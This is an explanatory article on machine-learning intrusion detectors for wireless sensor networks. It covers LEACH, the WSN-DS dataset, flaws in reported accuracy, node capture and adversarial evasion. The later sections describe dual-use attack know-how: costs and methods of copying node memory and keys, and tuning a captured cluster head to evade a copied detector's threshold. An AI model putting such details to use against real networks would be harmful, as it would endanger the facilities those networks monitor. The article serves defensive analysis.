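# Securing machine-learning intrusion detection in wireless sensor networks

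## How sensor networks work and where an intrusion detector fits

A wireless sensor network is a group of small devices, usually battery-powered, that take measurements of their surroundings and send them by radio to a central computer. Factories use these networks to monitor the condition of machines, cities use them to measure air pollution, and armies use them to watch ground they cannot patrol. The devices are cheap and often left unguarded, so an attacker may be able to interfere with the radio traffic or take over some of the devices. An intrusion detection system (IDS) is software that monitors a network or device and raises an alarm when behaviour looks like an attack. Many researchers propose building this software with machine learning, which means fitting a statistical model to records of traffic instead of writing the detection rules by hand. In a sensor network, such a detector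 relies on evidence supplied by the devices and often runs on their battery power.

### From the sensor to the base station

Each device in a wireless sensor network, called a node, has a microcontroller, a radio, a sensor and usually a battery. Suppose a chemical plant has fixed 100 temperature nodes to its pumps and motors. The base station, also called the sink, is a better-powered computer in the control room that collects the network's data. When a node on a pump bearing measures 71 °C, its microcontroller puts the reading and the node's identity into a packet. The radio could send the packet straight to the control room, but transmitting over a long distance uses a lot of a small battery's energy. Many networks therefore divide the nodes into clusters. In each cluster, one node, the cluster head, gathers its neighbours' readings, combines them and forwards the result. The control room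 might then receive one average temperature for a pump hall with twenty nodes.

The best-known protocol of this kind is LEACH (low-energy adaptive clustering hierarchy), which Heinzelman, Chandrakasan and Balakrishnan, in *Energy-Efficient Communication Protocol for Wireless Microsensor Networks*, presented in 2000. LEACH divides time into rounds. At the start of a round every node draws a random number between 0 and 1 and compares it with a threshold. If the number is below the threshold, the node becomes a cluster head for that round. For a node that has not yet served in the current cycle of 1/P rounds, the threshold is

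T(n) = P / (1 − P × (r mod 1/P))

where P is the share of nodes that should be heads and r is the number of the round. For a node that has already served, the threshold is zero. With P = 0.05, the best value for the 100-node network that Heinzelman and colleagues simulated, the plant would have about five heads at a time. In round 0 every node has a 5% chance. The nodes that serve then drop out of the draw and the threshold for the rest climbs, to 10% in round 10 and 100% in round 19, so every node serves once in twenty rounds.

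Each new head broadcasts an advertisement, and all heads use the same transmission power. The other nodes keep their receivers on and send a join request to the head with the strongest signal, which is usually the nearest. The head then sends its members a schedule that gives each one its own time slot (time-division multiple access, or TDMA), so a member can switch its radio off outside its slot. The head has to stay awake to receive all the readings, merge them into a single signal (aggregation) and make the long transmission to the base station. After a preset time, the next round begins with a new draw.

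In the simulations, this arrangement used seven to eight times less energy than direct transmission to the base station. Rotating the cluster heads accounts for much of the gain in lifetime. When each node started with half a joule, the first node died in round 932 under LEACH, but in round 80 when the same heads served throughout. The simulations left out the energy used to form the clusters, so they overstate LEACH's advantage. The threshold for choosing heads is also based on turns served and ignores remaining energy, which is reasonable only while all nodes start with equal energy and use about the same amount. *An Application-Specific Protocol Architecture for Wireless Microsensor Networks* (Heinzelman, Chandrakasan and Balakrishnan, 2002) describes a variant in which a node's chance of becoming head depends on its share of the energy left in the network.

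Aggregation saves energy because most data travels only as far as the cluster head, which also makes the head an attractive target. In one round of a simulated LEACH network with 100 nodes, four heads received 4,564 data packets from their members and sent 238 on to the base station (Almomani, Al-Kasasbeh and AL-Akhras, 2016, *WSN-DS*). An attacker who controls a head can discard or alter the readings of a whole cluster, and the base station has no originals to check them against. It is also not hard to become a head. Each node runs the draw itself, so its neighbours cannot check whether a node that advertises itself as a head really drew a low number. Since members join the head with the strongest signal, an attacker with a more powerful transmitter can recruit more of them.

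### The attacks that detectors look for

Four attacks on LEACH recur in research on detectors, largely because Almomani and colleagues included them in WSN-DS, a simulated dataset still widely used for testing. In a blackhole attack, a malicious node becomes cluster head and drops every packet its members send. In a grayhole attack, also called selective forwarding, it drops only some packets, chosen at random or by content. A plant operator would notice if a whole pump hall stopped reporting, but might blame a few missing readings on radio interference.

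A flooding attacker sends many cluster-head advertisements at high power. Other nodes use energy receiving them, and distant nodes that join the attacker use even more transmitting to it. In a scheduling attack, a malicious cluster head gives all its members the same time slot, so their packets collide and the data is lost.

Other attacks target the routes that packets take across a network. In a sinkhole attack, a malicious node advertises an unusually good route to the base station to draw its neighbours' traffic through itself. A Sybil attacker presents several identities from one device, which can give it several votes when nodes vote on a decision. A wormhole is a fast private link between two attacking devices in different parts of the network. Packets enter at one end and reappear at the other, so distant nodes treat each other as neighbours. Karlof and Wagner's *Secure Routing in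 Wireless Sensor Networks* introduced the sinkhole attack and described crippling attacks on all the major sensor-network routing protocols of the time, none of which had security as a design goal.

Attackers can also combine these attacks. A sinkhole or wormhole draws traffic to the attacker, who can then drop packets as in a grayhole attack. A detector that recognises only dropped packets may therefore raise an alarm well after the attacker has started drawing in traffic.

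### Why encryption leaves a gap

Encryption hides the content of a message from anyone without the key. Authentication lets a receiver check where a message came from. The sender computes a short code from the message and a secret key, and the receiver repeats the computation and compares the results. An outsider who invents a temperature reading cannot produce the right code, so the receiver rejects the packet.

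This protection fails against an insider, a compromised node that still holds valid keys. Attackers can often reach nodes physically, and one who extracts a node's keys can encrypt and sign a false reading just as the honest node would. Some misbehaviour involves no forgery. A grayhole head breaks no cryptographic rule when it fails to forward a packet, and a scheduling attacker can sign its harmful timetable with a valid key. Almomani and colleagues therefore describe cryptography as the first line of defence and an IDS as the second, which is the standard argument for adding a detector.

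The division between outsiders and insiders is slightly oversimplified, because an outsider can jam the radio channel without any key, and a wormhole can carry encrypted packets the attacker cannot read. An insider is still harder to detect, because the only remaining evidence is the node's behavior.

### How a detector decides

A signature-based detector, also called a misuse detector, compares current activity with descriptions of known attacks. A rule might raise an alarm when a head assigns two members the same slot. An anomaly-based detector flags departures from a model of normal behaviour. *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (Liu, Tayeen and colleagues, 2026) describes signatures as effective against known attacks but weak against new ones, while anomaly detection can catch unknown attacks but tends to raise more false alarms when legitimate behaviour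 changes. In the plant, restarting a production line after maintenance changes both the temperatures and the traffic, which could cause such a false alarm.

Models also differ in how they learn. In supervised learning, someone has labelled each training record, for instance as "normal" or "grayhole", and the algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels. Unsupervised learning uses unlabelled records and looks for structure in them, such as clusters of similar behaviour. A supervised classifier for named attacks resembles a signature detector, except that the algorithm derives the patterns from examples. It can output only the classes in its training data, so it has no category for an attack that nobody labelled. Anomaly detectors often learn from unlabelled or purely normal traffic, so the operator does not have to collect attacks, but must be confident that the supposedly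 normal period was free of them.

### Where the detector runs

A detector on an ordinary node can read the node's own battery level, memory use and radio activity, but it can overhear only those neighbours within radio range. A node that observes its neighbours and reports on them is called a monitor. In LEACH, members save energy mainly by sleeping through other members' slots, which a monitor cannot do while listening to its neighbours. Almomani and colleagues consider a full IDS on every node inefficient for such resource-limited devices.

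The cluster head receives every member's packets, so it can compare readings from neighbouring sensors and notice a member that sends too much or falls silent. But it learns little about other clusters. Under LEACH the cluster-head role also rotates, so every node would have to store the detector or receive it when its turn came. More seriously, the malicious node is itself the cluster head in the blackhole, grayhole and scheduling attacks, so a detector placed there would run on the attacker's machine.

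Energy and memory are far less scarce at the base station, and software there can compare all the clusters over long periods. However, the base station can't observe events directly and receives only what the cluster heads forward. A low packet count from the pump hall could result from a grayhole attack, a weak radio link or a cluster with few members that round.

Designers often combine the three positions, with nodes observing and the base station analysing. In the scheme that Almomani and colleagues simulated, every node watches several neighbours and reports on them at the end of each round to its cluster head, which passes the reports on. When each node watched three neighbours, up to three of the 100 nodes had no monitor. With five neighbours, every node had at least one in all five simulated scenarios. But in four of those scenarios at least one node had only a single monitor, so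 one dishonest report could have wrongly cleared or accused it without being contradicted. The reports also pass through the cluster head, which may be the node under suspicion. Almomani and colleagues suggest that in such cases a monitor could report directly to the base station, though this would use more energy.

### Attacks on the model itself

A detector that learns from data gives attackers a target that a hand-written rule does not. The standard vocabulary for these attacks comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which classifies them by the stage of learning and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

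Evasion happens after training, when the attacker changes the input so that the detector classifies an attack as normal. A grayhole head in the plant might drop one packet in twenty instead of one in two, if the detector tolerates that much loss. Poisoning happens during training. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or alters training records, for example by misbehaving throughout the period from which the detector learns what is normal. In model poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters. Federated learning is especially exposed to model poisoning. Devices train locally and send model updates, not raw data, to an aggregator that combines them, so a compromised device can send a harmful update.

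Model extraction is an attempt to obtain information about a model, such as its structure or parameters. Vassilev and colleagues classify it as a privacy breach, but with an intrusion detector the larger worry is that an attacker can use a good copy to practice evasion in private.

How much the attacker knows matters as much as what the attacker can change. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including its training data and the model's structure. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works internally but may be able to submit inputs and observe the outputs. A gray-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as which traffic features the detector uses but not its learned parameters. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical, because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have, and treat white-box attacks mainly as a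 worst-case test. That ranking fits a model on a guarded server better than one in a sensor network, because if the plant stores its detector on the nodes, an attacker who captures one may be able to read the model from its memory.

Defences against these attacks also have weaker foundations than encryption does. Vassilev and colleagues point out that widely used learning algorithms have no information-theoretic security proofs, and that most defences are supported by experiments, whose results a new attack can overturn.

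### How to read a detection score

Three measures recur in the experiments. Each starts from a count of the detector's right and wrong answers, where "positive" means that the detector reported an attack:

- Recall is the share of attacks that the detector catches: true positives / (true positives + false negatives). Some papers call it the true-positive rate or the detection rate.
- Precision is the share of alarms that are correct: true positives / (true positives + false positives).
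- The false-positive rate is the share of normal cases that trigger an alarm: false positives / (false positives + true negatives).

Precision depends heavily on how rare attacks are. Suppose the plant's detector examines 10,000 records, of which 100 come from attacks, with a recall of 95% and a false-positive rate of 2%. It catches 95 attacks but also raises 198 false alarms among the 9,900 normal records. Only 95 of its 293 alarms are real, a precision of about 32%. Its accuracy, the share of all records it classifies correctly, is still 98%, though a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99%.

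## How the detectors are trained and tested

A supervised detector needs thousands of labelled records of network activity. In 2016 Almomani and colleagues found no published dataset of this kind for sensor networks. Many researchers were instead using KDD Cup 99, which was built for local area networks of ordinary computers. The team therefore simulated a sensor network under attack and published the records as WSN-DS. Later researchers have reported accuracies of up to 100% on it, but those figures depend heavily on how the simulation produced the records and how each researcher split them into training and test data.

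### What WSN-DS contains

The records come from NS-2, a program that simulates network traffic packet by packet. Almomani and colleagues used it to run LEACH on 100 nodes in a 100 m by 100 m square, with the base station 75 m beyond one edge. Nodes started with either 5 or 50 joules of energy, and each simulation covered an hour of network time. In the attack scenarios, 10%, 30% or 50% of the nodes were malicious.

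Each record describes one node during one round. The original paper lists 23 attributes, which are the label and 22 features (inputs to the model). The features include the time, the node's identity, cluster head, energy use and distance from the head, and counts of the advertisements, join requests, schedules and data packets it sent and received. Later researchers describe a version with 19 columns, including the label, that lacks signal strength, remaining energy and two of the distance measures.

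Of the 374,661 records, 340,066 are normal. The rest are 14,596 grayhole, 10,049 blackhole, 6,638 scheduling and 3,312 flooding records. The simulated grayhole heads drop packets at random, and the flooding heads send between 10 and 50 advertisements. Some scheduling attackers give all their members the same time slot, while others make members share slots in pairs or groups of five.

All four attacks come from cluster heads, so an ordinary member's record is always normal. A model can classify every member correctly using only the column that marks whether a node is a head. Distinguishing malicious heads from honest ones is harder, and accuracy averaged over all records partly obscures how well a model does this.

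Every node broadcasts a hello message at the start of the simulation. Each node then collects evidence by monitoring the first five neighbours it hears from until the simulation ends. Since each of the 100 nodes watches five neighbours, a node has five monitors on average, but the number ranged from one to ten. None of the four simulated attacks involves a monitor falsifying its reports.

Almomani and colleagues checked the simulation against equations for LEACH over the first 14 rounds, before any node died, and every count matched. With four heads, for instance, the other nodes should receive 4 × 99 = 396 advertisements, and they did. This confirms that the protocol ran as designed, but it also means that no advertisement or join request was lost in those rounds. In a factory, interference would probably block some of them. A detector trained on traffic without such losses has little chance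 to learn the difference between a poor radio link and a grayhole attack.

### From 92.8% to 100%

The first detector trained on WSN-DS was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 11 units. Almomani and colleagues tested it by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the records into ten parts, trained the network on nine and tested it on the tenth, and repeated this until each part had served as the test set. The network correctly classified 92.8% of blackhole, 99.4% of flooding, 92.2% of scheduling and 75.6% of grayhole records, along with 99.8% of normal ones. Its overall accuracy was 98.5%. A classifier that labelled every record "normal" would miss every attack but still be 90.8% accurate, because 340,066 of the 374,661 records are normal.

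Most later work uses groups of decision trees, which classify a record through a series of threshold tests. *MLSTL-WSN* (Talukder, Sharmin and colleagues, 2024) compared six kinds of model and reported a best accuracy of 99.92%. *Enhancing Security in Wireless Sensor Networks* (Al Sukkar and Al-Sharaeh, 2025) combined the votes of five models and reached 98.12%. *Enhancing intrusion detection in wireless sensor networks* (Pandey, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) tuned the settings of a random forest, which averages many trees trained on different samples of the data, and reached 99.67%. *Machine Learning-Driven Intrusion Detection for Securing IoT-Based Wireless Sensor Networks* (Munaye, Gebeyehu and colleagues, 2026) reported 99.87% with XGBoost, which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier errors. *A novel improved deep learning model based on Bi-LSTM algorithm* (Al-Khatib, Heilat and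 colleagues, 2025) claimed the highest accuracy, 100%, using a neural network designed for sequences.

| Work | Reported accuracy | Score for always answering "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| Almomani and colleagues | 98.5% | 90.8% |
| Talukder and colleagues | 99.92% | about 20% |
| Al Sukkar and Al-Sharaeh | 98.12% | about 20% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 99.67% | 90.7% |
| Munaye and colleagues | 99.87% | 90.8% |

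The right-hand column varies because two of the teams balanced the five classes before testing. Always answering "normal" is right only one time in five on balanced data. The accuracies therefore can't be ranked against each other, since 98.12% on balanced data may be a better result than 99.67% on the original mix.

Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. In a second test, Almomani and colleagues trained the same network on 60% of the records and tested it on the other 40%. It made 3,681 errors, but in 3,061 of them it confused blackhole and grayhole attacks, so the operator would still have received an alarm. If any attack label counts as an alarm, the 2016 network caught 99.6% of the attack records, with a false-positive rate of 0.4%. By the same calculation, Pandey and colleagues' tuned forest caught about 98.3%, with a false-positive rate of about 0.13%. The newer detector raised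 fewer false alarms but missed a larger share of attacks, mainly because it labelled 84 of 1,309 scheduling records as normal. Much of the apparent progress since 2016 may therefore be in identifying the type of attack correctly.

### What a 0.2% false-positive rate means in operation

The 2016 network classified 99.8% of normal records correctly, so its false-positive rate was 0.2%. If the chemical plant ran this detector on its 100 nodes, each round would produce 100 records and an average of 0.2 false alarms (100 × 0.002), or one every five rounds. Rounds in the published sample of WSN-DS begin 50 seconds apart, so at that pace the operator would get a false alarm about every four minutes.

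Now suppose that one node mounts a grayhole attack in one round of a thousand. Those thousand rounds, which last about 14 hours, produce 100,000 records:

- False alarms: 99,999 × 0.002 ≈ 200
- Expected correct detections, at the grayhole recall of 75.6%: 1 × 0.756 ≈ 0.76
- Share of alarms that are true: 0.76 / 200.76 ≈ 0.4%

Even a detector that caught every attack would raise this share only to 0.5%. The lower false-positive rate that Pandey and colleagues report would still produce about 130 false alarms for each attack. More than 9% of the records in WSN-DS are attacks, so the same detector looks far more precise in tests than it would in this plant.

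For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, or one false alarm per 100,000 normal records. WSN-DS is too small to confirm such a rate. The 40% of the dataset used for testing in 2016 held about 136,000 normal records, on which a detector this good would raise only one or two false alarms.

The calculation understates the detector's usefulness in one respect, because it leaves out repeated alarms. An attacker who drops packets for days produces many attack records, so the operator could wait for several alarms about the same node before acting. Waiting would help if false alarms fell on nodes at random, but less if they kept falling on the same honest node, such as one with a weak radio link.

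### Clues that a real network would not supply

A test score is too high if the model can use information it would lack in deployment, a problem called data leakage. The simplest form is a record that appears in both the training and the test data. Munaye and colleagues found 8,873 duplicate rows in WSN-DS, about 2.4% of the total, and removed them before splitting the data. Pandey and colleagues evidently kept them, since their test set of 74,933 records is a fifth of the full dataset. So few duplicates cannot explain an accuracy above 99%, but they could affect a difference as small as the 0.25 percentage points gained by tuning the forest.

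The identity column is a more serious problem. An ID in WSN-DS combines a stage, a round and a node number, so 101021 is node 21 in the first round. Node 21 appears three times in the sample rows that Almomani and colleagues print, always as a blackhole attacker. A model could learn that node 21 is malicious, which would be useless in a plant where the attacker had captured a different node.

Munaye and colleagues say that their final model excludes the ID and the time, although elsewhere they list time among its inputs. They keep the column that identifies each node's cluster head, which ranks second in importance among the model's inputs. In the sample rows, a head's entry in that column is its own ID. Since every attacker is a head, the attackers' IDs remain in the data even after the ID column is removed.

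Other columns reveal the attack because of how the simulation implements it. An honest LEACH head broadcasts one schedule to all its members, but the simulated scheduling attacker sends each member a separate message, so an attacking head with 54 members records 54 schedules sent. The rule "more than one schedule sent" picks out all six scheduling attackers in the printed sample. A real attacker could evade this rule by broadcasting one schedule that repeats the same slot.

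Grayhole attackers are almost as easy to spot in the sample. An honest head merges one packet from each member into a single packet, so it should forward the number of packets it received divided by the number of members. One grayhole head received 1,350 packets from 75 members and should have forwarded 18, but it sent 7. The seven grayhole heads in the sample forwarded between 28% and 55% of the expected number. High recall on attacks this crude is little evidence that a detector would catch a head that drops one packet in twenty.

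### How the records are split

Because attack records are scarce, many researchers create artificial ones. SMOTE (synthetic minority oversampling technique) takes a rare record x and a similar record x′ of the same class, and places a new record between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ drawn at random between 0 and 1

One grayhole head in the sample received 1,350 packets and forwarded 7, and another received 1,349 and forwarded 9. If SMOTE paired them with λ = 0.5, the artificial head would have received 1,349.5 packets and forwarded 8. Adding such records after setting the test data aside gives the model more attacks to learn from. If they are added before the split, an artificial record can end up in the training data while one of the two real records used to make it is in the test data, so the model trains on a near-copy of a test record.

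The algorithm published by Talukder and colleagues resamples the data before splitting it into ten folds. Resampling increased the flooding class from 3,312 records to 339,820, so about 99% of the flooding records in the tests were artificial. This leak between training and test data cannot fully explain the high scores. When the task was only to separate attacks from normal traffic, XGBoost scored 99.72% without resampling and 99.76% with it. Munaye and colleagues describe the safer order of splitting the data first and adding artificial records only to the training part.

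Even with correct resampling, records from the same simulation end up in both the training and test sets. Pandey and colleagues shuffled all the records before dividing them 80:20, and Talukder and colleagues also shuffled theirs. The model may then train on a malicious node's behaviour in round 3 and be tested on the same node, in the same position, in round 4. A plant operator needs to know how the detector performs on a network that was not in its training data. Researchers could estimate this by training on some simulation runs and testing on others.

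Munaye and colleagues grouped records by node identifier, so that records with the same identifier stay on one side of the train-test split. If they used the dataset's ID column, the grouping would achieve little, because the ID changes every round. They also report a separate test on 30% of the data, but they say only that this split kept the class proportions equal.

Pandey and colleagues applied their method to three datasets with different columns, so they had to train a new model for each. Their results show that the training method works on different kinds of data, but they did not test whether a detector trained on one network would protect another with a different layout or routing protocol.

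### Other datasets

WSN-BFSF (Dener, Okur and colleagues, 2023) is a newer dataset, also simulated in NS-2, with 312,106 records covering blackhole, flooding and selective forwarding attacks. The columns listed by Al Sukkar and Al-Sharaeh show that each record describes a single event, such as a node sending, receiving or dropping a packet. A WSN-DS record summarises a whole round, so a model trained on one dataset cannot run on the other without new features.

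The event column can show that a node dropped a packet because the simulator logs it. In a real network, a malicious node would be unlikely to report the drop, and its neighbours could only infer it from the missing transmission. The list also includes the time and several node numbers, which raises the same concern as in WSN-DS that a detector could memorise node identities.

Al Sukkar and Al-Sharaeh reported 100% accuracy on WSN-BFSF for one of their two voting methods, though their text and results table differ on which one. Logistic regression, a simpler model that adds up weighted features, reached 78.9%, while a single decision tree was nearly perfect. The tree may have memorised the data by isolating particular times and node numbers, or it may have captured real patterns that a weighted sum misses. The researchers raise the possibility of overfitting, in which a model learns details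 of its training data that do not hold elsewhere.

*Data generation and knowledge sharing for robust intrusion detection in IoT systems* (Kaveh, Johnsson and Rohner) describes another option, a dataset generated with Cooja, a simulator for devices that run the Contiki-NG operating system. The simulated nodes use RPL, a routing protocol for low-power networks, instead of LEACH. The two attacks are a blackhole and DIS flooding, in which a node repeatedly asks its neighbours for routing information and makes them use energy on replies. The dataset covers many network layouts, so a researcher could train a detector on some and test it on the rest. This would directly test whether the detector works on layouts it wasn't trained on, though only within one simulator and one protocol.

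Some papers on sensor networks use no sensor-network data. *ANALYZING SUPERVISED LEARNING MODELS FOR INTRUSION DETECTION* (2025) reports nearly flawless detection on NSL-KDD, a revised version of KDD Cup 99, and concludes that the models suit sensor networks with limited resources. Al-Khatib and colleagues reported 99.9% on KDD Cup 99. One of that dataset's attack classes covers ordinary users who gain administrator rights, but a temperature sensor normally has no user accounts. Neither dataset contains LEACH cluster heads or radio time slots, so testing on them can't show whether a detector recognises a scheduling attack.

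Pandey and colleagues also tested on CICIDS2017, which contains attacks on passwords and websites, and reported 99% accuracy. Munaye and colleagues rejected that dataset for their study because it represents company networks and lacks the routing behaviour of sensor nodes. Such results may be relevant to the base station, which is often an ordinary computer connected to other networks, but they are weak evidence about attacks between nodes.

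Physical hardware would be a stronger test, because real radios lose packets and real batteries run down unevenly. Munaye and colleagues describe WSN-DS as coming from a testbed, but in their summary of the dataset they list the NS-2 simulator as its source. They trained their model on a workstation, and Talukder and colleagues ran their experiments on an ordinary Windows computer. Both groups' scores measure how well a model classifies stored records from a simulation, and do not include the errors a detector would make when data arrived late or not at all.

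## How attackers capture nodes and what a captured node gives them

A real attacker who captures a node may steal a key and take over a monitor, which the simulated attackers in WSN-DS never do. *First stage detection of compromised nodes in sensor networks* (Ding, Laha and Yenduri, 2010) divides node capture into three stages: the attacker physically takes the node, puts it back in the field, and has it rejoin the network, where it can attack as an insider. While holding the node, the attacker can try to copy its keys, software and any detection model stored on it.

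### Copying a node's memory

Hartung, Balasalle and Han (2005), in *Node Compromise in Sensor Networks*, tested the Mica2, then the most widely used sensor node. It had 128 KB of flash memory for the program, 4 KB of EEPROM for stored data and 4 KB of SRAM, the working memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. The researchers copied the flash and EEPROM in under a minute with a programming board and a serial cable. Copying the SRAM took seconds but required a debug adapter, which connects to the interface developers use to inspect a running chip. Designers had generally considered SRAM the safest place for a key. The cable cost a few dollars, a programming board cost tens to hundreds of dollars, and the software was free.

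An attacker still has to find the keys in the copied data. This was easy with TinySec, a package that encrypts and authenticates sensor-network messages, because its key was at the same SRAM address in every program the researchers tried. TinySec also gives all nodes the same key, so one captured Mica2 exposed the whole network's traffic.

The minute that Hartung and colleagues timed covers only the copying, from a node whose interfaces were open, and excludes the time needed to reach the node, open its case and put it back. In *Tampering with Motes*, Becher, Benenson and Dornseif (2006) compared physical attacks by the effort they require, because most security protocols assumed that nodes could be captured but nobody knew how hard that was. They found ways into the external memory, the debug interface and the bootstrap loader, a small program that loads new software. They also stressed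 that a captured node has to be missing from the network for a substantial period, which could give the attacker away. Cvrcek, Lewis and Stajano, in their slides *Attacks on MICA\* Networks*, cite this work for the view that physical attacks are difficult, which is compatible with the fast copying that Hartung and colleagues measured.

The memory of industrial nodes can be harder to read. In *Reverse Engineering WirelessHART Hardware*, Novella Lorente (2015) examined nodes built to WirelessHART, a wireless standard for industrial automation that the chemical plant might well use. He extracted the join key, which admits a device to the network, from a development node but failed to extract it from a real device. The microcontrollers in such nodes have protections against reading their memory, but these are off by default, so a node's safety depends partly on whether someone turned them on.

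Some attackers may not need to remove the node. A chip's power consumption varies slightly with the data it processes, and power analysis uses these variations to work out a secret key. De Meulenaer and Standaert, in *Stealthy Compromise of Wireless Sensor Nodes with Power Analysis Attacks*, recovered encryption keys from two common nodes, the MICAz and the TelosB, while both kept running and sending their usual messages. They needed recordings of about 40 encryptions on the MICAz and 80 on the TelosB. Collecting these recordings would take about 13 hours from a TelosB that sends one packet every ten minutes, and a few minutes from a MICAz that sends every second.

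The researchers attacked their own encryption software, which had no countermeasures, and assumed that nobody would notice the attacker working beside the node. That assumption is more plausible in a large outdoor network than in a staffed pump hall. The attack recovers only keys, so it would not reveal a detection model stored in the node's memory.

### Protection in newer microcontrollers

Many microcontrollers now offer readback protection, which stops a debugger from copying the internal memory. *Microcontroller Readback Protection* (Khan, 2020), a white paper from the security company NCC Group, concludes that this protection can prevent casual copying when manufacturers implement it well and developers use it correctly. Both conditions often go unmet. The nRF51, a chip for wireless devices, blocked direct reads of its memory but left the processor's registers visible, and a researcher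 used them to recover the entire program. The manufacturer closed this gap in the next series. Older PIC18F chips with a different flaw were still on sale in 2020, and some developers tried to protect data on chips that had no readback protection.

Khan also estimates what an attacker needs to repeat an attack that somebody has already developed:

| Weakness | Equipment cost | Time per attack |
|---|---|---|
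| Partly restricted debug interface | under $100 | seconds to minutes |
| Timing or power leaks in the bootloader | under $1,000 | a few hours |
| Faults induced by disturbing the chip's power, clock or circuits | from under $5 to about $3,000 | minutes |
| Opening the chip and probing its circuits | a specialised laboratory | one or two days |

Developing an attack is much harder. Finding a flaw in a debug interface can take an experienced researcher weeks or months, and an invasive attack can cost between a thousand and a million dollars to develop. An attacker who has developed an attack for one of the plant's nodes can reuse it on the other 99 if those nodes have the same chip. Some companies sell data extraction from common chips for under $2,000. Khan puts the cost of breaking most general-purpose microcontrollers at no more than a few tens of thousands of dollars.

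Secure boot should prevent an attacker from installing a modified version of a node's software, but it does not hide the node's keys. Before the node starts, a small trusted program checks that the main software is genuine. Researchers have defeated secure boot by exploiting programming errors and by disturbing a chip's supply voltage at the right moment.

A secure element is a separate, tamper-resistant chip that stores keys and performs the cryptographic operations itself. The keys never enter the microcontroller's ordinary memory, so a copy of that memory would not contain them. An attacker who controls the microcontroller could still use the secure element to authenticate false readings, but only while in control of that node. The secure element would not protect a detection model stored in ordinary flash. Khan notes that hardened chips can include encrypted memory, a protective mesh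 and detectors for voltage disturbances, but that a laboratory with enough funding can extract secrets from any hardware.

Cost has long been the main objection to such hardware. Hartung and colleagues considered it too expensive for most deployments in 2005, and de Meulenaer and Standaert gave the same reason for its absence from most nodes. Gollmann, Krotofil and Sauff, in *Rescuing Wireless Sensor Networks Security from Science Fiction*, warn against treating such limits as permanent, since smart cards gained the resources they needed once applications required them. An operator has to compare the cost of adding the chip to every node with the damage an insider could do.

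### Access and risk vary by site

Stajano, Cvrcek and Lewis (2008), in *Steel, Cast Iron and Concrete*, interviewed the manager of a large suspension bridge and a contractor who looks after some of a subway's tunnels. Both were considering sensors to detect structural damage, and neither expected the sensors to trigger an action without a human decision.

The bridge's control room overlooks the bridge, so its operators can check sensor readings against what they see. The bridge manager thought that losing the whole wireless network would do little harm. The tunnel operator had no such view, and staff could inspect the tunnels only at night, when trains were not running. He was therefore more willing to trust the sensors, and losing them would affect him more. A captured node could mislead him for longer than it could mislead the bridge's operators, although a tunnel may be harder for an outsider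 to enter.

Stajano and colleagues left physical attacks out of their experiments because they reasoned that an attacker who could reach the sensors could do far more damage with explosives for a similar effort. They still thought someone might capture a few nodes, but was unlikely to capture a majority. Locks offer limited protection, since they remark in their slides that getting through a padlock is quite easy. The explosives argument is also weaker for an attacker who wants to stay hidden, such as a contractor in the chemical plant concealing a failing pump.

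An attacker may also be able to take over nodes by radio. Stajano and colleagues found that XMesh, commercial networking software for the MICAz, had an optional feature for reprogramming nodes remotely without authentication. Anyone able to send traffic to the network could install new software on every node. The estimate that attackers will capture only a few nodes therefore holds only if they cannot take over nodes remotely.

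### What capture yields against a detector

A captured node's valid keys make the attacker an insider. The attacker can use the keys on the node itself or, if the attacker can read them from the node, on a more powerful device such as a laptop.

If the captured node monitors its neighbours, the attacker also controls its reports on them, and a detector at the base station has to rely on such reports.

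Capturing a node also gives the attacker control over some of the detector's inputs. Only the node can measure its own battery level, memory use and internal activity, so the attacker can replace these measurements with normal-looking values. If the operator retrains the detector on data from the live network, the false values enter the training set.

A captured node may also contain the detection model. Hartung and colleagues were looking for keys, but their copy of the Mica2's flash would have included any model stored there. An attacker might not need to understand the model's code, because running the copied program on another node of the same type would show which inputs raise an alarm.

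This matters most when every node runs the same model. Because LEACH rotates the cluster-head role, a detector designed for heads is likely to be on all 100 nodes. An attacker could capture the least protected node, perhaps one beside the perimeter fence, and learn how the detector in the best-guarded pump hall works. In Vassilev and colleagues' terms, capturing one node turns a black-box attacker into a white-box attacker against every node.

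Suppose the copied model raises an alarm when a cluster head forwards less than 60% of the expected packets. The attacker can find this threshold by testing the copy on a laptop, without triggering an alarm in the plant, and then program a malicious head to forward 65%. Replacing the model is also less effective than replacing a stolen key with a new random one, because a new model trained on the same data would probably have a similar threshold.

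### When the monitors are compromised too

Several monitors per node should reduce the danger from any one of them. Suppose that each node in the plant has a 10% chance of being compromised, independently of the others. The chance that attackers control all of a node's monitors is then:

- With one monitor: 0.1 = 10%
- With five monitors: 0.1⁵ = 0.00001 = 0.001%

Four extra monitors appear to make the risk 10,000 times smaller. However, if the network accepts the majority's verdict, an attacker needs only three of the five:

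10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

On average, about one node in the 100-node plant would have a compromised majority among its monitors.

Even this figure is too optimistic if the attacker captures adjacent nodes. Monitors have to be within radio range of the node they watch, so they are often close to one another. Someone who gets into a pump hall can reach many of them in one visit. Suppose the attacker captures ten of the twenty nodes in one hall and none elsewhere. The share of compromised nodes in the plant is still 10%. Now take one of those ten nodes and choose its five monitors at random from the other nineteen in the hall, nine of which are compromised:

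| | Independent captures | Ten captures in one hall |
|---|---|---|
| All five monitors compromised | 0.001% | 1.1% |
| At least three of five compromised | 0.86% | 44% |

The chance of a compromised majority is about 50 times higher than under the independent model, although the attacker holds no more nodes on average. An attacker who knows which nodes monitor which can do even better by capturing one node and its five monitors. This takes six captures, or 6% of the network, and leaves that node with no honest monitor. In the monitoring scheme behind WSN-DS, where some nodes had only one monitor, two captures could be enough.

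Attackers can choose their targets in this way because radio traffic reveals part of the network's structure. In *Modeling Node Capture Attacks in Wireless Sensor Networks*, Tague and Poovendran (2008) model an attacker who eavesdrops before deciding which nodes to capture. Finding the best set of nodes is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case efficiently. However, the attacker does not need the best set, and the paper also discusses a reasonable approximate method.

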